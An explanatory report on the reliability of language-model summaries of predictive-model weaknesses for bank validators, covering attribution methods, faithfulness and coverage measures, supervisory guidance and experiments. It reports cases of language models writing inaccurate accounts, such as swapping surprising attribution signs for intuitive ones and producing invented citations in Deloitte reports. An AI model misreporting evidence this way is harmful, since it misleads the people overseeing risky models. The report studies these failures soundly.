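# Language-model summaries of model vulnerabilities for risk managers and auditors: how reliable they are and how they fail

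## How test results become a written summary, and where errors enter

A predictive model is a program that has learned from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new one. Banks use such models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, detect fraud and plan how much capital to hold. Every model has vulnerabilities, meaning conditions under which it performs worse than its users assume. For example, it may perform worse for a certain group of borrowers, in a certain state of the market or when an input has been manipulated. Institutions run tests to find these conditions, and the tests often produce hundreds of numbers.

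A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn those numbers into a vulnerability summary, which describes in prose where and how another model is weak. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, proposed such summaries as part of a set of programs for testing financial models, to make the results easier to interpret for risk managers, auditors and regulators who do not work with the underlying metrics.

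### How institutions look for weaknesses

A bank might use a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. The model's inputs, called features, are the applicant's income, debts, length of credit history and type of employment. The bank compares the estimated probability with a cutoff. A missed default is a borrower whose estimated probability was below the cutoff but who later defaulted.

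Testers run the model on past cases whose outcomes they already know. A common overall measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model can do well overall and still fail on some groups of borrowers, so testers also split the data. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, recommend comparing performance by loan type, credit score or loan size relative to property value, and then narrowing down the range where errors concentrate. In one of their examples, a model predicts well for credit scores between 600 and 750 and fails below 500 and above 800. If testers don't know in advance which groups matter, they can use a clustering algorithm to group similar borrowers and then compare error rates across the clusters.

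Suppose a bank tests an invented credit model on past loans, 200 of which ended in default. The model missed 40 of them. Splitting the defaults by type of employment gives this table:

| Borrowers | Defaults | Missed by the model | Share missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 40 | 18 | 45% | 31 to 60% |
| All others | 160 | 22 | 14% | 9 to 20% |
| Everyone | 200 | 40 | 20% | 15 to 26% |

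The interval is the range of true miss rates that are plausible given a sample of this size. The intervals here use the Wilson method, which *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a statistical toolbox for subgroup analysis, also uses for rates of this kind. The interval for the self-employed is wide because it is based on only forty defaults. But it does not overlap the interval for other borrowers, so the existence of the weakness is much more certain than its size. If the bank lent more to the self-employed, so that they accounted for half of all defaults, the overall miss rate would rise from 20% to about 29% without any change in the model.

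Subgroup tests show how a model performs under the conditions in which the bank collected its data. To learn what happens when conditions change, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest comparing performance across periods, simulating an economic downturn and measuring how far important inputs have drifted from their historical values. They also suggest adding small random errors to the inputs, since a slight change in reported income should not reverse a loan decision.

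Manipulated inputs are a harsher test than random errors because an attacker chooses the changes that do the most damage. Baviskar assumed an attacker who knows the inner workings of a credit model and can shift each input by at most 0.05 on a standardized scale. Under the strongest attack, the model's AUROC fell from 0.7350 to 0.6575.

### From the model to the decision

Testing a model produces tables of error rates, results under stress, and attributions (explained in the next part). A person or program selects some of this evidence and puts it in a prompt (the text given to the language model) with instructions about length, tone and audience. The language model then writes the summary, which a reader uses to decide whether to approve the tested model, restrict its use, order more tests or send it back to its developers.

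The choice of which results to give the language model is easy to overlook, but it limits what the summary can cover. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave their language models only the three most influential features for each prediction, together with a profile of the applicant. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, gave theirs four. These limits are sensible for a short explanation of one decision, but in a report on a whole model, the language model can include a finding missing from its prompt only by guessing it correctly.

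The readers of such reports have different jobs. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes how banks divide the work: developers build and test a model, independent validators check it, and internal auditors check the validators. Supervisors outside the bank may read the same material, under principles such as those in *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A developer can rerun a test that looks odd, but a senior manager may have only the written summary.

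Language models have also begun to do some of the validators' own work. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that check a model's documentation, rebuild the model to see whether the results match the original's, and assess whether the model suits its business purpose.

### Attributions, and the gap between one prediction and a whole model

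Much of the research on language-model explanations starts from attributions, which are signed numbers measuring how much each feature moved a prediction up or down. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now the most common method for computing attributions. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

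SHAP starts from a base value, the prediction one would expect without knowing anything about the applicant. It reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averages these movements over every possible order of revealing them. The averaging is necessary because the effect of one feature can depend on which others are already known. The attributions then add up exactly:

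prediction = base value + sum of all attributions

Suppose the base value of the invented credit model is 20%, and it predicts a 35% chance of default for one applicant.

| Feature | Attribution, in percentage points | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| High debt relative to income | +15 | 1 |
| Long credit history | −8 | 2 |
| Self-employed | +6 | 3 |
| Four-year loan | +2 | 4 |

The sum is 20 + 15 − 8 + 6 + 2 = 35. Rank ignores the sign, so the long credit history, which lowers the predicted risk, ranks above self-employment, which raises it. A written explanation has to give both the rank and the direction correctly, as in "Credit history was the second-largest factor and lowered the predicted risk." Writing "raised" instead of "lowered" would be a direction error.

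*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a different attribution method, a year before SHAP. LIME generates many altered versions of the case, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum, to the predictions near the original case. The weights in that sum serve as attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that with LIME's usual settings the attributions need not add up to the prediction.

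In a published example, Van den Bulck and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain why a model rejected a loan applicant in a German dataset. In the explanation, the strongest factor against the applicant was the 48-month loan, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The applicant's credit history counted in their favor.

That text explains one prediction, whereas a vulnerability summary describes a whole model. The summary can't be derived directly from such explanations, because an attribution shows what moved a prediction but not whether the prediction was right. In the example above, self-employment added 6 points to the predicted risk, yet the same model misses 45% of the defaults among self-employed applicants. A reader who saw only the attribution might infer that the model's predictions for these applicants are cautious. Finding the missed defaults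 requires comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

A feature's attribution in one case does not reliably indicate its attribution in others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) plots the attributions for age for one patient and 50 similar patients. Some were positive and some negative, even among patients of nearly the same age. Averaging over many cases gives a better picture of which features matter in general, but the usual average ignores the signs, so it cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

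Most direct evidence about the accuracy of language-model summaries comes from explanations of single predictions. This evidence applies to reports on whole models insofar as both involve putting signs, ranks and values into words. But reports on whole models also require picking out the few findings that matter from hundreds of test results, which a prompt with three or four rows doesn't test.

### Where errors enter

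Errors can enter in three places: the test results can misrepresent the model, the summary can misstate the results, and the reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate summary.

Evidence is valid when it matches how the tested model really behaves. The most familiar threat to validity is a small sample. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) warns that results for small groups are often uninformative and may be unreliable, and groups shrink quickly when testers combine attributes, as with self-employed renters under 30. Searching many groups also risks false findings. Among 20 groups without any real weakness, one will on average look significantly worse at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so Sutariya and Petersen correct for the number of comparisons. The gap for self-employed borrowers in the invented model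 is large enough to remain statistically significant after such a correction for a hundred groups, but a gap half that size would not be.

A test can produce accurate numbers but measure the wrong thing. In a test on chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found a significant difference between racial groups in how often a model wrongly marked scans as clear, but no significant difference in AUROC. A perfect summary would have missed the problem if the evidence had contained only AUROC.

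Attributions can themselves be unreliable. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a set of attributions as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". SHAP requires a definition of what it means for a feature to be "unknown", and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that two standard definitions agree only when the features are statistically independent, which income and debt rarely are. Their survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In a case study of credit-card default, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest features kept their ranks from one model to another, while those in the middle often moved. *Towards Rigorous Explainability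 by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models for which even exactly computed SHAP scores are misleading about which features matter.

A summary is faithful when its statements agree with the evidence the language model received. Researchers often use "faithfulness" more broadly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, apply it to how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning, which covers the quality of both the evidence and the prose. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assess the prose separately by checking the ranks, signs and values in a text against the SHAP table, which they assume is correct.

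In one of their experiments, they reversed the signs in the tables before passing them to the language models, and some of the resulting texts contained the original, more intuitive signs. Those statements contradicted the tables but happened to be closer to the tested model, so a check against the model alone would have counted them as successes. In ordinary use, this tendency to replace surprising signs with intuitive ones would do harm, because a surprising sign may be the finding that a validator needs to see.

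Errors can also enter a summary when its source documents conflict. In one of the synthetic cases Ahmadi Achachlouei built to test AI validators, the developer's note claims that predicted and actual default rates agree acceptably, but the data for one segment show 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. If a language model repeated the developer's claim, its summary would have a source but contradict the test results.

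A summary can also be faithful to the evidence in every sentence and still omit important findings. Coverage is the share of important findings that the summary mentions. *NEURON* (2026), a study of explanations for clinicians, measured it as the share of total SHAP attribution that belongs to the features mentioned in the text, and reported 0.942. That measure suits an explanation of a single prediction, but for a report on a whole model, a tester would first have to decide which findings count as important.

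Summaries are stable if their content stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, even if the wording differs. *NEURON*, for example, checked whether repeated texts mentioned the same clinical factors. Stable summaries can still be inaccurate, because a language model can repeat the same mistake every time.

An accurate summary can still mislead its reader. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who looks at SHAP values from a model of heart disease. The value for age is negative for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old one, so the doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if the first patient were older. In one of their examples, the prediction falls with age because changing the age also changes the contributions of other features. Readers can make a similar mistake by treating attributions as causes. An attribution of 15 points for debt does not mean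 that paying off the debt would lower the borrower's real chance of default by 15 points.

Plausibility is how convincing a summary sounds, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has serious consequences, and Pratama and Tseng argue the same about fluent but ungrounded reasons for credit decisions. Usefulness is the measured improvement in a reader's decisions. Satisfaction and confidence are not evidence of usefulness, since a plausible text can raise both while leaving decisions unchanged or making them worse.

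A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and perform better, even though the highlights don't show how the model works.

### One weakness in four sentences

A language model given the earlier table of missed defaults might write, "The model misses 18% of defaults among self-employed borrowers." This is unfaithful to the table, because 18 is a count of borrowers and the correct share is 45%. The error makes the group on which the tested model performs worst look slightly better than the 20% average, and a reader without the table could not detect it from the sentence alone.

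The sentence "The model misses 45% of defaults among self-employed borrowers" matches the table, but it presents an uncertain estimate as settled. The estimate is based on 40 defaults, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. If the table didn't include this interval, a reader checking the summary against it would find no error. The testers would have to add the interval to the table, because rewording the summary could not supply it.

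The summary "The model detects 80% of borrowers who default" is true and faithful to the test results, but it omits the model's weakness on self-employed borrowers, the one finding that should concern the bank. A manager who plans to expand lending to the self-employed could read it and approve the model.

A better sentence would be: "In the test data, the model missed 18 of 40 defaults among self-employed borrowers (45%, with a 95% interval of about 31 to 60%), compared with 22 of 160 among other borrowers." Nothing in the table supports adding "because their incomes fluctuate", though that reason is plausible and might make the sentence sound more convincing. Testing whether the better sentence is also useful would require giving it to some readers and the bare table to others, then comparing what they decide about the model.

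## What supervisors and auditors require, and how such summaries are used

US bank supervisors have not set a maximum error rate for written summaries of model tests, but they have described sound validation. A workable standard based on that description is that a summary is reliable enough if the people who depend on it can still do what supervisors expect of them.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the current joint guidance on model risk management, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), states that it replaces SR 11-7, which had guided US banks since 2011. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an overview by the law firm Orrick, also lists the OCC's 1997 guidance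 for examining credit scoring models among the withdrawn documents.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces SR 26-2, states that it sets no enforceable standards and that the agencies will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The agencies reserve the right to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

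### What the US agencies expect of a validation

The agencies describe validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, identifying its limitations and errors, and clarifying how the bank should use it. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They also compare its outputs with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. The table of missed defaults for the invented credit model is an example of this analysis. Validators continue to monitor the model after approval because products, clients and markets change.

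A summary of that table that left out the self-employed borrowers would defeat the purpose of the validation, however sound the tests were.

A summary's accuracy matters more when a bank uses a model before validation is complete, which the agencies accept in urgent cases. Sound practice then includes telling the relevant people about the model's limitations and considering controls such as limits on its use. Those people may read only a written summary.

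The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to make others act. A language model can gather material for a challenge, but it has no standing to make a developer act. Using one can also weaken validators' independence. If the developer picks the test results and writes the prompt, a validator who reads only the summary relies on the developer's choices about what to include. Validators can avoid this by choosing the results themselves or keeping the full test output available.

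The 2026 text covers documentation briefly. The agencies note that adequate documentation supports continuity and helps a bank manage repairs to a model and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. SR 11-7 went further, calling for enough detail that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

Effective challenge requires traceability, the ability to follow a statement back to the result that supports it. An expert who reads that a model misses 45% of defaults among self-employed borrowers cannot challenge the claim without finding the supporting table, the period the data cover and the cutoff the testers used. The 2026 guidance does not list traceability as a separate expectation.

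According to the agencies, internal auditors should judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, and generally should not repeat the validators' work. An auditor reading a summary therefore needs to know both whether it is right and whether the bank would have noticed if it were wrong. This requires records of the evidence and prompt given to the language model, the model version, the first draft and the reviewer's changes, none of which are in the final document.

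How much effort this work deserves depends on the model's materiality, the agencies' term for its exposure (such as the size of the portfolio it affects) combined with its purpose. A direction error in the summary of a mortgage model can do more damage than the same error for a model that picks customers for a mailing.

The agencies also ask banks to consider risks that several models share, for instance because they rely on the same data or methods. They do not mention summaries in this context, but the same reasoning applies. If a bank uses one language model to summarize all its validations, the same fault could appear in every summary, and comparing the summaries would not reveal it.

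### When the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as a program that estimates the probability of default. In a footnote, they exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are new and changing fast. In the same footnote, they leave controls for excluded tools to the bank's own risk management and governance.

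The guidance excludes generative and agentic models, but nothing in it extends that exclusion to documents about other models. The credit model therefore stays in scope regardless of who or what writes about it. If a language model writes "18%" where the table shows 45%, and a manager approves the credit model as a result, the bank has failed to communicate a limitation of a covered model. It could not excuse that failure by pointing out that an excluded tool made the error.

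The agencies do not specify how a bank should test the language model itself, who should check it, how often, or whether a person must approve each summary. They do say that banks using "external resources" to help manage model risk should oversee that work properly and integrate it with their own, which might apply indirectly. But they do not explain whether a language model rented from an outside company counts as such a resource, or whether they meant only consultants and similar firms.

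A framework that the OCC (2026) published for its examiners on 4 November fills some of the gap. It applies mainly to generative and agentic "super intelligence", the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence. Under the framework, a bank may classify a system's risk by what could happen if it fails, how much agency it is given and how closely humans oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC writes that a simple program allowed to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

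A bank could easily put a vulnerability summary in a low-risk class because it is internal drafting. But if senior managers approve a large lending model based mainly on the summary, it could have the same consequences as the lending decision. The OCC's example is convincing when somebody will check the draft against its sources, but much less so when readers use the draft in place of them.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for these systems, with the frequency and independence of checks adapted to outputs that vary and to models that outside providers keep updating. It adds that banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events is very important for summaries, because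 a tool could get 99 sentences in 100 right and still be dangerous if the wrong one describes the group on which the tested model fails.

The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, but some may follow. In April, the OCC announced that the three agencies planned to issue a formal request for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic tools (The Daily Record, 2026). Such a request gathers views before the agencies decide whether to act.

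### British and European rules, and standards on audit evidence

The British rules treat language models differently, as they apply to all models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since 17 May 2024. They consist of five principles, including independent validation, and cover banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

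The PRA's definition of a model is also wider than the US one. Both start from a quantitative method that processes input data, but the PRA allows the output to be qualitative. A language model that turns test results into prose therefore fits the PRA's definition far better, even setting aside the US exclusion. Firms seem to read it that way. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record members of this forum of companies and regulators noting that generative systems often end up in the high-risk class under SS1/23. The February minutes show that members discussed how the expectations apply to parts of a system, such as its prompts.

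A bank active in both countries might therefore have to validate its summarizing tool as a model in London while governing it under its own policies in New York. Participants in roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025 complained that differences between British, US and EU rules raise costs and keep firms from using the same AI system across borders (Bank of England, 2026).

SS1/23's documentation standard is close to the old US one. The test, as quoted in Andrew Gadsden's *PRA SS1/23 and Third-Party AVMs*, a guide to the rules for property valuation models, is whether an independent expert could understand how a model operates and identify its main assumptions and limitations. A summary that omits a major limitation would not pass this test by itself.

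British supervisors have also questioned the evidence that many summaries rely on. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* slides (2025) warn that SHAP, LIME and similar methods are likely to mislead users about how important features are when the features are correlated, as they usually are in real data. The PRA's researchers compared the methods' rankings with a known true ranking for four types of model. In some combinations of method and model, a feature that truly ranked 46th appeared in the top ten. The US agencies mention interpretability measures as a practical way to assess some models but do not include this warning.

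The slides show that documents written by people contain errors too. The PRA found firms whose policies rated every machine-learning model as at least medium in complexity, but whose inventories listed some as low. A language model that drew on such an inventory would probably repeat the mistake. The PRA also suggested that monitoring every six months may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves. A summary of such a model can become outdated between reviews, so it needs to state when the tests took place.

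The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Providers of such systems must prepare technical documentation and instructions covering accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. These documents should report facts such as a high miss rate among the self-employed. The Act does not specify who or what must draft them, and its list of high-risk uses does not include summarizing test results. Its duty to disclose machine-written text applies to text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, which would rarely include an internal validation report. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

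External auditors may also come across these summaries, because banks use credit models to estimate the loan losses in their accounts. International Standard on Auditing 500, *Audit Evidence*, requires auditors who use information produced by the audited company to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for their purposes. Where necessary, they must obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete. Both requirements apply whether a person or a language model wrote the information. For a vulnerability summary, accuracy corresponds roughly to faithfulness and completeness to coverage, and an auditor cannot check either by reading the summary alone.

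### Documented use and recorded failures

There is little public documentation of banks using language models to write validation reports, and even less of how often the drafts are wrong. Baviskar's summaries for risk managers were part of a research proposal. The group of agents described earlier, which checks documentation and rebuilds models, shows what such systems can do, but not that a bank relies on them.

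ValidMind, a supplier of model risk management software, advertises a feature that uses a language model to write descriptions of test results for a model's documentation. Banks can therefore already buy something close to a vulnerability summary. The advertisement contains no information on how many validators use these descriptions in final reports, or how heavily they edit them first.

The OCC, a bank supervisor, disclosed in a footnote to its November framework that it had prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content. It did not specify which passages the AI drafted or what the reviewer corrected. The framework is also a policy document with few numbers, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of reports on hundreds of test results. The disclosure does show that the OCC considers AI drafting with human review acceptable for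 its own official documents.

Banks' risk departments may be slower to adopt such summaries. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables said these departments are cautious about AI, partly because expertise is scarce and partly because they want to be able to show comprehensively that they comply. The participants disagreed about whether this much caution was desirable. Their comments were about AI across the whole firm, but the same departments would have to accept a tool that summarizes their own tests.

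The best-known fabrications in professional reports come from outside banking. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. It was an assurance review of a system for enforcing welfare rules, so its purpose resembled that of a model validation. The report cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The following month, Canadian journalists found citations to nonexistent research in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

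These cases show that invented material can get through a large professional firm's internal checks, but not how often it does. They also concern references rather than test results. A wrong miss rate is harder for outsiders to catch than an invented book, because checking it requires the bank's own table rather than a library catalog.

Outside readers exposed the errors in both reports because the reports were public. Validation reports are normally confidential, so a similar error in one of them would be less likely to become public. The lack of well-known incidents in model validation is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare there.

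### Whether human review is enough

The usual safeguard is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person reads the machine's output before anyone acts on it. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that regulators, including Bank of England executives, consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The regulators want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as institutions would have done before adopting the technology.

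For vulnerability summaries, this would mean that someone is accountable for the choice of test results, the prompt, the checks and how the summary reaches decision-makers. A reviewer who sees only the final text does not control any of these.

Other objections to human review concern speed and scale. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a central banking conference in June that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent was probably unrealistic. At the Bank of England consortium's June meeting, members said that firms rely widely on human review but that it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more testing, including simulations of how a system responds to unexpected data. Participants in the earlier roundtables also wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring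 the outcomes of whole systems.

These objections are weaker for vulnerability summaries than for trading or payments. An agent can complete many transactions before a person has looked at one, but a validation summary can be held until someone has compared it with the tables. The problem of scale could return if easier drafting led banks to produce far more reports. Consortium members warned in June that the newest models can generate analysis in large volumes, and that more of it may contain errors.

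There are also good reasons to keep the reviewer. A validator may know things that were not in the prompt, such as the bank's plan to expand lending to the self-employed, and can recognize that one row of a long table has become the most important. The validator can also delay approval or send a model back, the kind of influence the US agencies associate with effective challenge. The consortium's working group on explainability recommended human review, along with adversarial testing and auditable records of decisions.

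The OCC's framework allows the amount of review to vary. As Morrison Foerster explains, human-in-the-loop generally means that a person approves an output before its use, while human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, how much work it does and how easily the bank can reverse a mistake. Summaries used to approve large credit models have serious consequences and are few, so these criteria favor having a person approve each one before use.

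That argument depends on reviewers noticing errors when they have the evidence in front of them, and only experiments with readers can establish whether they do. It also leaves open what reviewers take responsibility for when they sign. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a committee of the UK Parliament asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. Such guidance could determine whether a manager who approves a credit model based on a machine-written summary need only read the summary carefully, or whether the bank must also have tested the tool that wrote it.

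## Experiments that compare the text with known attributions

Besides reviewing each summary, a bank can test the tool that writes them. The most direct way is to give a language model known attributions and count the places where its output differs from them. Such experiments measure only how faithful the output is to the attributions, not whether the attributions are valid.

### Ranking features with and without the answer

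Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, using 39,239 loans taken out through the US lending platform LendingClub between 2007 and 2011. Each loan had 24 features, such as annual income, loan purpose and credit score. Borrowers repaid about six loans for every one they defaulted on.

The researchers trained two models to predict default. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so each product serves as an attribution. XGBoost combines many decision trees and can capture effects that depend on several features at once. They computed XGBoost's attributions with SHAP. XGBoost was clearly the better predictor.

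The researchers drew 500 cases from the loans held back for testing: 125 defaults the model predicted correctly, 125 defaults it missed, 125 false alarms and 125 correctly predicted repayments. For each case, they asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to list features in order of importance. Newer models have since replaced all three.

They scored the lists with two measures. Overlap@K is the share of the K most important features that also appear in the language model's top K. Kendall's tau measures whether two lists put the same features in the same order. Suppose a language model had to rank the features for the applicant in the invented credit model:

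| Rank | According to the attributions | According to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High debt relative to income | Long credit history |
| 2 | Long credit history | High debt relative to income |
| 3 | Self-employed | Low income |
| 4 | Four-year loan | Self-employed |

The lists share three of their four features, so Overlap@4 is 0.75. Geng and colleagues compute tau only from the features that appear in both lists. These three features form three pairs. Two are in the same order in both lists and one (debt and credit history) is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A tau of 1 means the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and values near 0 mean no relation. Neither measure takes signs into account, so a language model could get the direction of every feature wrong and still score 1 on both.

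In the first experiment, the prompt listed the feature names in the correct order, with instructions to copy them exactly and not to reorder them using knowledge of credit risk. Geng and colleagues found one wrong name among about 72,000 (3,000 outputs with 24 names each). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" where the list had "2 Years". In all the other outputs, both measures were exactly 1 at every cutoff they checked.

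The outputs in this experiment were ranked lists, not prose, which matters because a supplier may want to quote the result. The prompt forbade explanations, and the published example of its input contains names without signs or sizes, so the language models had no opportunity to make a direction error or an unsupported causal claim. The experiment shows that they can copy a list, which an ordinary program can do without errors. A vulnerability summary may well include such a list, for example of the segments with the highest miss rates, but readers learn what the list means from the sentences around it.

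In the second experiment, the researchers withheld the ranking. The language models saw the applicant's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that contributed most to the prediction. In the zero-shot version, the prompt contained no examples. In the few-shot version, it contained two loans with their correct top four features: the training loans with the highest and the lowest predicted probability of default. The average Overlap@4 was as follows:

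| Tested model | Language model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average overlap of 4/24, or about 0.167, with the four correct features. Three of the six zero-shot results are below that level, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude it. The other three are slightly above it. Random picks would miss all four correct features in 46% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed all four in 381 of 500 cases (76%) for logistic regression.

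Guessing without any information would give a score close to chance. To score far below chance, a language model must consistently pick features that the tested model does not rank highly. This pattern most likely comes from general beliefs about what makes a borrower risky, which Geng and colleagues also suggest. However, they do not report which features the language models chose instead, so the explanation remains an inference.

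The reference rankings may be partly responsible too. The data contain two versions of each borrower's FICO score, a common US credit score, labeled "highest" and "lowest". They are four points apart in every published example, and in two of the published rankings both are among the top three features. A language model that named four different reasons would list the credit score once and lose a point, although its answer might be more helpful to a reader.

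The two examples in the few-shot prompt raised every score. Some of this gain may come from the model reusing feature names from the examples, which for logistic regression reveal seven features that can matter most. Even with the examples, only 21 of 3,000 answers named all four correct features, compared with none of 2,994 without them.

The researchers also asked for complete rankings of all 24 features. Overlap@K can be misleading when K is large, because a random ranking would also score high. GPT-4-turbo's zero-shot Overlap@20 for XGBoost was 0.821, slightly below the 0.833 (20/24) expected by chance. For the top five features, where chance is 0.208, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.228 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.242. Kendall's tau ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 across all settings for these two language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash never returned a complete list.

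A better language model would not solve this problem. It might know more about credit, but one applicant's data do not reveal how a particular credit model weighs its inputs. The same applies when a language model writes a report on a whole model without the test results.

### Checking free prose against the table

Prose is harder to score than a list because someone first has to work out what it claims. One option is to ask people to rate its accuracy. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, compared 20 answers from a GPT model with answers from fixed templates in conversations about credit and diabetes predictions. Experts rated the GPT model's answers less factually correct than the template answers, while laypeople rated them more correct.

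The raters also disagreed within each group. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement on factual correctness was 0.02 among the three most consistent experts and 0.04 among the three most consistent laypeople. Ratings this inconsistent are a poor measure of a summary's error rate.

In December 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues published a method that uses a comparison instead of ratings. One language model writes an explanation from a SHAP table. A second language model reads the explanation without seeing the table and records each feature's rank, its sign and, if the text gives one, its value. A simple program then compares these entries with the table.

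The second language model should extract rank 2, a negative sign and the value 12 from the sentence "Credit history, at 12 years, was the second-largest factor and lowered the predicted risk." If the table contains the same three entries, all are correct. If the sentence had "raised" instead of "lowered", only the sign would be wrong. The accuracy for ranks, signs or values is the number of correct entries of that type divided by the number that the second model could extract.

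This way of counting has two side effects. The calculation excludes any feature or value that the text omits, so a text that covers very little can still score 100%, and coverage needs a separate measure. If a text swaps two features, both ranks are wrong, so one mistake counts as two.

The second language model can also make mistakes, so the researchers tested it on two sets of 60 explanations. It found errors in every explanation in the first set, which was written from scrambled tables. The researchers wrote the second set themselves from correct tables, and the model flagged eight of those explanations. Seven of the eight contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, which left one false alarm among 53 correct texts. However, the scrambled tables probably produced several errors per text, so this test doesn't show how often the method would miss a single wrong sign in an otherwise correct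 summary.

The main experiment covered 60 predictions about German loan applicants, Portuguese students and football teams. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large 2 each explained all 60 in four separate runs. Depending on the language model and the run, they got between 0.4% and 4% of signs wrong, and at most 4% of values. They got ranks wrong more often, in up to 18% of cases. The researchers' own explanations were no better on signs, with about 3% wrong.

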